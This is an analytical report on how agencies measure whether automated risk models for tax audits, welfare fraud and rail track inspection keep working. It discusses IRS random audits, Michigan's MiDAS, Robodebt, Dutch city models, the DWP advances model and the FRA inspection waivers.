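Research on private-sector fraud proposes a similar compromise. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that choosing claims by past predictions can lead to inconsistent learning, meaning that the model may not approach the truth however many claims it sees. The paper proposes investigating the highest-scoring claims most often but not always, and the lowest-scoring ones rarely but with some positive probability.

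*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) reserves some checks for exploration and describes several ways to choose them. Investigators can check transactions at random or check those the model is least sure about. The paper calls purely random selection suboptimal because it includes some transactions on which the model is already confident. That is a drawback if the aim is to train the model quickly, but more of an advantage for an agency worried about silent degradation, since the benefits office's model was confident about exactly the claims where the new fraud appeared. One of the paper's strategies serves both aims by checking mostly uncertain transactions and a few random ones.

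Henderson and colleagues, a team that included IRS staff, measured the trade-off on real tax data. They treated the NRP audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, with 500 pieces of information on each return. Each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. They scored each method on how much unpaid tax it found and how accurately it estimated the average underpayment across the pool, and repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

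The method they designed, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts the underpayment on each return.
2. The method can audit a few of the highest predictions outright.
3. It sorts the returns into groups by predicted risk.
4. For each remaining audit, it picks a group by lottery, with better odds for riskier groups, and then a return at random within that group.
5. It weights each finding by the chance that the return had of selection.

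| How the 600 audits were chosen, and how the average was estimated | Tax found | Average error of estimate | Standard deviation of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions; estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest predictions, 10% random; estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
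| The same audits; estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, version with more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, version with steadier estimates | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Selecting a tenth of the audits at random reduced the tax found by about 5%, though the confidence intervals of all the methods except purely random selection overlapped. It also cut the average error of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax but produced an estimate that was steady but wrong, which is misleading because steady figures look trustworthy.

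Henderson and colleagues conclude that public agencies need methods that are right on average, such as adaptive bin sampling. But in their results for a single year of 600 audits, adaptive bin sampling's estimates were typically off by 25% to 31%, counting both average error and standard deviation. The model's estimate, which is biased, was off by about 10% when a tenth of audits were chosen at random.

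The unbiased method's errors shrink with more audits and cancel out over several years, whereas a faulty model's errors may do neither. If the standard deviation follows the usual square-root rule, 4,000 audits a year would reduce it from 24.5% to about 9.5%. An agency could also combine the two approaches using prediction-powered inference.

The experiment probably makes pure targeting look better than it would be in practice. The pool was a random sample of taxpayers whose makeup changed every year, so even when the method always selected the returns with the highest predictions, its audits continued to include unfamiliar ones. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

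### Letting a model choose the random sample

The IRS has moved towards a mixed design, but with far fewer audits. GAO lists the sample for each tax year:

| Tax year | NRP audits | Audits drawn by chance from all returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 2007 to 2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2015 | 14,200 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Limited to cases needed for estimates of improper payments |
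| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 5,500 |
| 2020 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

The IRS attributed the reduction to declining resources. For 2019 it selected 4,000 returns the traditional way and another 4,000 with the help of machine-learning models. It has used only the new process since.

The models score every return for its risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. The IRS then groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance, and draws 1,500 at random from these subgroups. Every return has a chance of being drawn. From the remaining returns, the IRS picks another 2,500 that are more likely to have a large change in tax. This second draw is targeted, but its audits count towards the research programme.

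A model can help choose the open draw's sample, even though that sample will later be used to check whether models work. The model only sets each return's chance of being picked, and the weights correct for those chances, which is also why misjudging return E did no harm. Suppose there are a million returns. The model puts 100,000 in a risky group, where 60% contain an error, and 900,000 in a safe group, where 10% do. The open draw takes 750 returns from each group. For simplicity, assume the targeted draw takes all 2,500 of its returns from the risky group, and that these are no more likely to contain an error than the rest of the group. Now suppose errors in the safe group double.

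| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the open draw, risky group | 450 | 450 |
| Errors found in the open draw, safe group | 75 | 150 |
| Errors found in the targeted draw | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Error rate across all 4,000 audits, unweighted | 51% | 53% |
| Error rate estimated from the weighted open draw | 15% | 24% |
| True error rate | 15% | 24% |

Each error found in the safe group represents 1,200 returns, and each one in the risky group represents about 133, so the weighted estimate matches the true rate. The targeted audits make up most of the total but show no change. An analyst who pooled all 4,000 audits without weights would report a rate more than three times too high and would see little change in it.

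A sample chosen with a model's help can still serve as a reference if every return has some chance of selection, if the IRS records that chance at selection, and if no chance is so small that one finding could greatly change the estimated national total. A bad model then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Staff must also complete the randomly assigned audits instead of dropping difficult ones, and according to TIGTA the IRS limits how many NRP returns they may drop. Auditors must base their verdicts on the taxpayer's records, not on the model's score.

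Documentation matters because the weights depend on each return's recorded chance of selection. When GAO reviewed the new process, several key documents were still drafts and did not explain how the IRS had set the risk levels used to group returns. The final technical documents included an instruction to split the data before running the models, but no explanation of how to do it. No set of documents was complete enough for an analyst to run the models independently. The IRS had also dropped the traditional method before evaluating the new one. Officials said they had not finished the documentation because they regarded the process as a pilot.

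The IRS has since fixed much of this. By August 2025 it had documented how it chose its models, set the risk levels and split the data, and GAO had closed three of the recommendations in its *Tax Gap* (2024) as implemented. But in May 2025, officials said work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

The plan for evaluating the new sample has a weakness. Its criteria include the number of audits that end in no change and the size of the tax changes in the rest. These measures make sense for targeted audits, but a good reference sample should contain many correct returns, because many taxpayers file correctly. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, more than half of the random audits found less than $200. If the IRS judges its reference sample by the no-change rate, it will be under pressure to make the sample less random.

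Smaller samples make the estimates less precise. For an error rate near 15%, a simple random sample of 14,200 gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, and one of 1,500 gives about 1.8. The smaller sample can still detect a large national change, but it is much less precise for particular groups. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a refundable credit for low-paid workers, and the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. With an error rate of 30%, the margin widens from about 1.8 points to at least 4. Federal guidance from 2018 asked for a margin of three points or less on improper payment rates, though later guidance gave programmes more discretion.

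The federal payment accuracy website's page *Internal Revenue Service* lists the share of this credit paid correctly as 72.7% for fiscal year 2024 and 67.3% for 2025. If the two figures came from separate random samples of 500 returns, chance alone could produce a gap that large.

IRS officials told GAO that they were looking for ways to combine operational audits with the NRP to make up for the smaller sample. This could work if the IRS keeps some random audits to correct the estimates. Without them, it would be estimating compliance from returns it selected because they looked noncompliant, which is why the most targeted method in the experiment was off by 16%.

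### The models that choose ordinary audits

TIGTA examined three sets of models that help select returns or issues for ordinary audits. All are unsupervised, meaning they learn from the returns and not from audit results. They compare each line with an expected amount, as the model that replaced the classifiers does, or look for outliers in the whole population.

Unsupervised models avoid the problem of selective labels because they use no labels, and the IRS builds new versions for each tax year from newly filed returns. But they measure how unusual a return is, not whether it is wrong. If most small contractors in a trade left out their cash income, a return without it would look normal. Only an audit could reveal the missing income, so these models need checking against audits at least as much as the older ones do.

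The IRS ran all its tests before deployment, and some were stronger than others. It ran a controlled pilot of the model that replaced the classifiers. It tested the Line Anomaly Recommender, which scores corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, on past audit results but ran no randomised trial. It tested its large partnership model without a pilot.

The large business division began using the Line Anomaly Recommender in March 2021, but TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the division still had no specific data on the results of audits the model had prompted. Slow corporate audits explain part of the gap. But the division uses the model to find returns for newly hired examiners, so even with more time, many of the findings will come from people who are still learning. A high no-change rate could mean that the model had picked sound returns or that trainees had missed the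 problems.

The IRS had even less evidence on how well its partnership model worked. It had chosen to audit 82 partnerships that it rated high-risk, with average assets above $10 billion, and none of the audits had produced results. The agency had also rejected GAO's recommendation to create activity codes for tracking the resources and results of partnership audits.

A fourth model, which would choose individual returns for audit, was still in a pilot, and the IRS had not decided whether to use it. The model brought in more tax per hour of auditing than the existing method but also had a higher no-change rate. Neither measure shows how much unpaid tax the model misses.

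TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to refine all the models already in use, for instance by looking at issues that auditors had added themselves and found productive. This is a good idea because those additions are among the few records of issues the model missed. TIGTA also suggested that the IRS could stop the model from recommending issues that consistently prove unproductive. That saves time, but auditors will then seldom look at those issues, and the IRS may not notice if one becomes a problem later. Checking the dropped issues in a small random share of audits would reduce this risk.

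The IRS agreed to use audit results in its monitoring, with the same staffing condition as for its measurement plans. Both promises also depended on new Treasury guidance. The IRS accepted a recommendation to combine several algorithms where appropriate and said it had already done so.

The IRS programme that audits refundable tax credits shows that long neglect can hide flaws. The evidence the IRS gave GAO that its rules were valid dates from 2001, as do its oldest risk scores. A separate scoring model, in use from 2009, had an arithmetic flaw. Under certain conditions, it could give a return a lower risk score than another return that had broken only some of the same rules. The IRS replaced the model in 2024.

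In the pilot, the replacement model selected largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. If that rate is accurate, many returns that deserved an audit had ranked too low for years without this showing in the programme's figures. But it may not be accurate, because the new model chose a high share of returns whose owners never answered or sent too little evidence, and the IRS counts those as changes. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond to its letters, so errors in these labels may affect them disproportionately. Random audits of credit claimants could help settle whether the rate is accurate, but their number has fallen to fewer than 500 a year.

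### Whether the random audits continue

The IRS's answer to TIGTA included a condition about staffing, and the agency soon shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to 77,000 in May (TIGTA, 2025). It opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than the year before (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story). Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2025 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*).

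The cuts also reached the people who design and oversee the models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the research unit, which also produces the tax gap estimate, had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of its staff at the start of 2025. The team responsible for AI governance across the IRS lost more than three quarters of its staff. One official said the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because there might be nobody to carry out the audits.

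Officials also told GAO that fewer audits would leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones, for example after a change in tax law. How much this matters depends on which audits are cut. DIF isn't trained on operational audits, so it could keep working if their number fell, but not if the random audits stopped.

The random programme was still active in August 2025, when the IRS finalised a memo on its annual sampling approach. In July 2025 the agency was preparing a new tax gap publication for summer 2026, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service was still asking Congress for compensation in 2026. This evidence suggests that the programme has continued, but it does not confirm that auditors were working on new random cases in 2026, or how many.

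The best available figure for its size comes from a plan made before the staff cuts. In 2024, officials told GAO that they expected to stay at 4,000 audits a year. If those audits followed the 2021 pattern, 1,500 of them would come from the open draw.

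## Welfare fraud detection: appeals and complaints as a substitute for checks

The IRS still has an auditor examine every return its models select. Some welfare agencies, however, have used software to accuse people of fraud, or bill them for debts, before any official had looked at the case. Evidence of the software's mistakes then has to come mainly from those people, who can appeal, complain, sue or talk to a journalist.

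Appeals and complaints arrive late and come only from people who are able to contest a decision. They also reveal only wrongful accusations, because people whose fraud the software missed have no reason to object.

### What each channel can reveal

| Channel | Wrong accusation | Wrongly refused claim | Missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Yes, if the person understands the decision and can contest it | Yes, on the same condition | No |
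| Complaint or lawsuit | Yes, often after many people have lost money | Yes | No |
| Press inquiry or records request | Yes, once victims or documents come to light | Yes | Rarely |
| Tip-off | No | No | Sometimes, if a neighbour or employer knows |
| Auditor's check of old files | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor also tests payments that raised no suspicion |
| Random audit | Yes | Only if the sample includes refused claims | Yes |

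Appeals are a poor measure even of wrong accusations. Suppose the benefits office whose model flags 1,000 claims, 400 of which have a problem, stops inspecting flagged claims and sends all 1,000 claimants a fraud notice. Then 600 notices are wrong. If 60 of those 600 people appeal and win, and 20 of the other 400 appeal and lose, the office can report that it overturned 6% of its notices (60 of 1,000) or that 75% of appeals succeeded (60 of 80). It can't work out the true error rate of 60% from either figure.

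If a vaguer notice halves the number of appeals, the share of notices overturned falls to 3%, although the notices are no more accurate. If 500 new problem claims go unflagged, recall falls from 80% to 40%, but the number of appeals doesn't change.

Appeals are selective labels because claimants choose which decisions to challenge. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced this problem when it tried to estimate how many people it wrongly refuses. Its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) gives two figures for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. If refused claims contain errors as often as claims in payment, the department underpays those claimants by £8.4 million a year. If every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who do appeal, the figure would be £304.8 million. DWP considers the second figure implausible because people with strong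 cases are more likely to appeal. But appeals alone can't show where the true figure lies between the two. For Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, the department had no appeals data.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether recipients had committed fraud. In many cases the system made the finding and set the penalty without any decision by staff. The agency ended this practice in August 2015.

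Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that a later state review had found 93% of the findings it examined to be wrong. The 93% applies only to the 22,427 cases reviewed by then (Associated Press, 2017), all of which the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a lower but still high error rate for these cases.

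| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | About 20,900 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, or the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff may also have deferred to the computer, as some inspectors do when they see a score.

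In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Spread evenly, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden income in every week of the claim.

Outsiders did much to expose this. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) followed a year of the station's reports on innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. The audit, published in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, since an accusation is hard to contest without knowing the reason for it. State officials refused to say what had gone wrong, so Government Technology looked for clues in appeal judges' decisions and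 in internal records obtained under freedom of information law.

The 93% figure became public in December 2016, after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested a review. That was more than three years after the system started and 16 months after the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone. Two months after the figure became public, the agency settled a federal lawsuit in an agreement that made its reforms binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

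By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a final total of 62,784 cases, with 85% of the accusations reversed. The 85% is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, because the agency would have had to reverse nearly all of the roughly 26,000 cases it reviewed last.

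None of these appeals, lawsuits or reviews measured how many improper payments the agency had missed, so auditors had to look for those separately. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of it to people in prison. The pandemic explains part of this, so the figure doesn't measure MiDAS alone. But according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, auditors also found that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and had set about half of its penalties too low, which people had no reason to appeal.

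### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a larger scale. It began in 2015 and compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Officials used to look into such mismatches before raising a debt. Under the scheme, software spread the annual income evenly over the year, and recipients had to disprove the resulting debt.

A student who worked only in the summer could therefore owe money for the months of study. In an account published by Austaxpolicy, the expert who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, called the practice completely flawed because many recipients don't have stable earnings. He also found it inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that averaging as the scheme used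 it was neither accurate nor lawful.

Appeals did reveal the error in Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous decisions and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, because the signal existed but officials didn't act on it.

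Nobody published an error rate like Michigan's for Australia's robodebt scheme. The scheme was found unlawful in 2019, which invalidated the debts without a check of each one. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The larger figure of A$1.73 billion in Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* covers all the unlawful debts raised, against more than 400,000 people. The royal commission reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions (The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*).

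### Wrong from the first day

Averaging wages was a bad way to find fraud from the day the Michigan and Australian systems started, so neither is an example of silent degradation. The method would have been just as bad if earnings patterns had never changed. A trial on a few hundred people with irregular work would have exposed the flaw.

An agency reviewing old decisions can tell a bad rule from a decaying model by sorting the decisions by date. A reversal rate that stayed at 93% from the first month to the last would point to a bad rule, while one that climbed from 20% to 93% would point to decay. The published Michigan totals pool all 22 months, so they cannot show a trend, but the system used a fixed formula that was wrong throughout, which points to a bad rule.

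The two cases still show how long an error can last after officials stop reviewing decisions. Tens of thousands of people in Michigan and hundreds of thousands in Australia had strong reasons to object, yet the practices lasted almost two years in Michigan and more than four in Australia. Missed fraud produces no such objections, so it could plausibly go unnoticed for longer, though neither case measures that.

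### Rotterdam's random sample

From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. The city had the means to measure how well the model worked. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and, through the city's mistake, its training data.

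The past investigations in the training data covered people picked at random, as well as people picked because of anonymous tips, the model's own scores, or "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had the label "fraud", which covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. In the city's random sample, the share was about 21%.

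The random sample makes it possible to estimate recall. If 21% of the 30,000 recipients had broken a rule, there were about 6,300 rule-breakers. According to internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection, so about 32% of the people it picked would have broken a rule. In 1,000 investigations, that is about 315 people, or 5% of all rule-breakers. A perfect model would have found only 16%, because the city could investigate only 1,000 people. Without the random sample, an analyst relying on the training data would have assumed 15,000 rule-breakers and estimated the model's recall at about 2%.

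The training data included 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset would have had about 880. But age was by far the model's most important variable, and young people got higher scores. The city also retrained the model every year on data that included the model's own selections, which created a selection loop.

Appeals could hardly have exposed any of this. According to the article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results. By then, hundreds of people had lost their benefits through investigations of high scorers (Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*). The city later told Lighthouse that it was redesigning the system.

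Rotterdam's records show that its model was weak, but not whether it got worse. Lighthouse tested only the version in use in 2020 and 2021, and a comparison over time would need the random sample's results and the model's scores for each year.

### Why Amsterdam stopped its pilot

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model called Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications for errors worth investigating. It used 15 features, none of which was the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports analysed this model too, this time with the city's help.

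The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. After the city reweighted the training data, most of this bias disappeared.

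From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The project was meant to reduce investigations, but they mostly increased, and the chance that one found a problem barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

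The training data explain part of the failure. More than half of the past cases in them carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city sent every application with a score above 0.56 for investigation. If the scores were accurate for a population in which half the cases were problems, then in a population with 7% the same score would mean a chance of only about 9%:

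odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

Lighthouse likewise concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. It could have come from differences between the training data and real applicants, or from the small numbers in a three-month pilot.

In the pilot, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Keeping caseworkers on a random half of the applications would have preserved the comparison. But the city did have people checking the model's flags, so it learned within months that the model was failing, whereas Michigan took three years to publish an error rate.

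### How the UK measures fraud and error

DWP runs both a fraud model and a large random audit, though the two barely overlap. It has reviewed samples of claims since 1995 and publishes an estimate of fraud and error every year. The latest estimate covers the financial year to March 2026 and rests on 13,043 claims for six benefits, about 0.05% of the claims in payment. Of these, 3,998 were for Universal Credit. The DWP methodology note describes the process:

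1. Analysts draw claims at random each month from those in payment.
2. A trained reviewer compares the records held on each claim and looks for officials' mistakes.
3. The reviewer interviews the claimant, usually by telephone, and for means-tested benefits asks for bank statements.
4. A fraud investigator follows up any suspicion.
5. Analysts apply the overpayment rate in the sample to total spending on the benefit.

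DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that overpayments made up 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion. For Universal Credit the rate was 8.5%, and 21 in 100 claims were overpaid. These figures include fraud that both models and officials missed.

The sample covers the benefits that made up 91% of spending in 2025–26. For the rest, DWP uses an older rate or assumes one, as *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), by the UK's National Audit Office (NAO), explains. The sample is harder to cut because the NAO needs the estimates every year to audit the department. The NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records that material fraud and error had led to a qualified opinion on the accounts for the 37th year.

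Reviewers can label a case as fraud on suspicion alone, and claimants who stop responding also count as fraudulent, much like the unanswered letters in IRS audits. When DWP began checking the evidence of Universal Credit claimants who later returned, it removed £130 million of assumed fraud from the previous year's estimate. Reviewers also don't check one health-related payment that about 2 million Universal Credit households receive.

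### What the sample can't say about a model

The annual estimate measures the overpayments that remain after the department has applied all its controls. If it rises, the cause could be a failing model, more attempted fraud, fewer staff or a change in who claims. The estimate is also too imprecise to show the effect of a small model. The Universal Credit overpayment rate fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year, and the change was not statistically significant, even though one percentage point of Universal Credit spending is about £790 million. The department's only machine-learning model deployed at scale had saved £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the NAO.

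That model screens requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. Fraud was missed after DWP removed a human step in July 2018 by letting people apply online, where previously they had to phone or come in. NAO's *Universal Credit advances fraud* reports that suspected fraud rose to more than 15,000 cases a month by July 2019 and fell to about 2,000 by December, after the department required a face-to-face interview. DWP noticed the surge soon after the change, so missed fraud doesn't always stay hidden, but a smaller or slower rise would have been easier to overlook.

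The model and other controls later replaced the compulsory interviews. The annual sample doesn't cover advances, so it can't test these controls. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a different check built into the model. Staff receive a mix of requests that the model rates high-risk and requests from a random control group, without seeing scores or knowing which requests the model selected. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection.

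This is a better design than any in Michigan, Australia or the Dutch cities, because random cases go to the same staff under the same conditions. If the control group represents all requests, recall follows from two numbers:

recall = share of requests flagged × (hit rate among flagged requests ÷ hit rate in the control group)

If the model's hit rate is three times the problem rate in the control group, the model catches 3% of the fraud when it flags 1% of requests and 30% when it flags 10%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so only the department can calculate the share of fraud the model catches. The department could also monitor the ratio for signs that the model is missing more fraud. If a new kind of fraud doubled the problem rate in the control group while the model's hit rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5.

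The control group may be too small for exact figures. DWP's permanent secretary told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the share of fraudulent advance requests, and infers it from wider statistics instead. The resulting ranges are wide:

| Financial year | Estimated losses on advances |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £20 million to £85 million |
| 2024–25 | £0 to £60 million |
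| 2025–26 | £20 million to £90 million |

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, credits the model with helping to more than halve the scale of the problem. The latest range of estimated losses is almost the same as the range for 2021–22, before the model went into use. The ranges overlap so much that losses could have risen, fallen or stayed level, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model has decayed or that it never worked.

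Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that staff rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. If savings continued at about £1.5 million a year, the model saved between 2% and 7% of the money at risk in 2025–26, based on DWP's range. DWP says its other controls prevented much more.

The same fairness assessment found that the model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, although fewer of those referrals proved correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often, but without a higher share of rejections. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. An earlier internal analysis became public only through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness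 analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*).

DWP could see these faults because staff review every flagged request. It would need the control group's results, split by age and nationality, to learn whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others. It would also need those results to retrain the model without creating a selection loop.

In July 2026, DWP's permanent secretary wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). In August, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported that it had received assurances during its own inquiry that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. A model can still refer more foreign nationals if it uses features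 that correlate with nationality.

### Scoring the random sample

DWP could test its newer models on its annual sample without any extra interviews. NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports four more in development and testing. Suppose one scores the 3,998 sampled Universal Credit claims before reviewers examine them, and flags 400, of which 200 turn out to be overpaid. About 840 claims in the sample are overpaid, so the hit rate is 50% and recall is 24%, with a margin of error of about three points. If recall then fell to 18%, the next year's sample would have a roughly 80% chance of revealing it.

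The test would work only for models that look for overpayments in claims already in payment, and only if analysts tracked the claims that drop out of the sample. In 2025–26 reviewers set aside 426 sampled Universal Credit claims because of planned or recent activity, which can include a review by another part of the department. A model's flag could have prompted some of those reviews. If analysts left out these claims, they would remove some of the model's successes from the test and underestimate its recall.

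## Infrastructure monitoring: rail track and lead water pipes

A railroad can use sensors to measure every mile of its track, whereas a benefits office can review only a small share of its claims. The railroad still has to check whether the sensor readings are right.

Rules dating from 1971 require US freight railroads to inspect their busier main lines by eye twice a week. An inspector walks the track or drives along it in a truck fitted with rail wheels. Railroads also use lasers and cameras on a railcar or locomotive to measure track geometry, which includes the distance between the rails (the gauge), their relative height and their alignment. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, sorts track into classes. Higher classes allow faster trains and have tighter geometry limits. A geometry defect is a spot outside the limits for its class. At a multiclass drop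 defect, the track meets only the limits of a class at least two steps lower.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

Gordon (2025), in *TGMS Waiver Petition*, asked the FRA on behalf of the Association of American Railroads (AAR) to let railroads replace most visual inspections with a monthly automated measurement of track geometry. The FRA granted part of the request for five years in a decision letter dated 5 December 2025 (FRA, 2025).

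| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Once a month | At least once a month |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return to the old inspection schedule | After two months above a limit | From the next week |
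| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if multiclass | 24 hours, or at once if multiclass |

The deadlines in the FRA's version start once a qualified employee reviews the data. The railroad must then send somebody to measure each automatically detected defect on the ground. It must also file monthly reports, which the FRA publishes, and report any derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, however small the damage.

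Halving the visits delays the discovery of defects that only people can see. If an inspector always spots such a defect on the next visit, it goes unnoticed for an average of 1.8 days with two visits a week and 3.5 days with one. Under the railroads' proposal, the average would have been more than seven days. After the first year, the FRA will consider whether to allow fewer visits.

### Test programmes that hardly tested fewer inspections

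Most of the evidence behind the waiver came from test programmes that six large railroads began from 2018 onwards. FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) describes programmes of 18 to 32 months, in which each railroad was to increase automated measurement and reduce visual inspections in phases. CSX, which ran the longest one, never tried to go below two visual inspections a week. According to the FRA's decision letter, several railroads never did. Those programmes could show what automated measurement adds to the usual visual inspections, but not what happens when there are fewer of them.

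The FRA also asked its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes railroads, unions and others, to agree on a way forward. A working group gave up after 11 meetings, and the committee closed the task in March 2024 without a recommendation.

The FRA had granted BNSF, one of the six railroads, a waiver for some of its routes in January 2021. In March 2022 it refused to extend that waiver to more routes and rejected a similar request from Norfolk Southern. Crawford (2022), a Republican member of Congress, criticized the FRA as inconsistent for refusing to prolong Norfolk Southern's test because it was unlikely to produce significant new data, then rejecting the waiver for lack of conclusive data. A federal appeals court later found the FRA's reasoning in the BNSF case "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection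 Goes National*.

### Two sides counting different defects

The railroads say that machines find far more track defects than people do. In BNSF's test, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated measurement combined with fewer visits by inspectors found 4.54, according to The Gazette's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce track safety inspections*. The track inspectors' union, BMWED, disagrees and says on its website that the automated system can detect 26% of track defects.

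That percentage is misleading. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), from a federation of transport unions, explains that geometry accounts for 6 of the 23 kinds of defect railroads must look for. The 26% is therefore the share of defect types, and does not show how often each type occurs. The BNSF comparison is misleading in the opposite direction, because it measures how well people find the defects that machines were built to find.

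The railroads' own filings make the disagreement easier to understand. BMWED compiled these figures from the records that three railroads submitted before they started using the waiver:

| | Defects found by inspectors | Of which geometry defects | Defects found by the automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, April 2026 | 252 | 0 | 60 |

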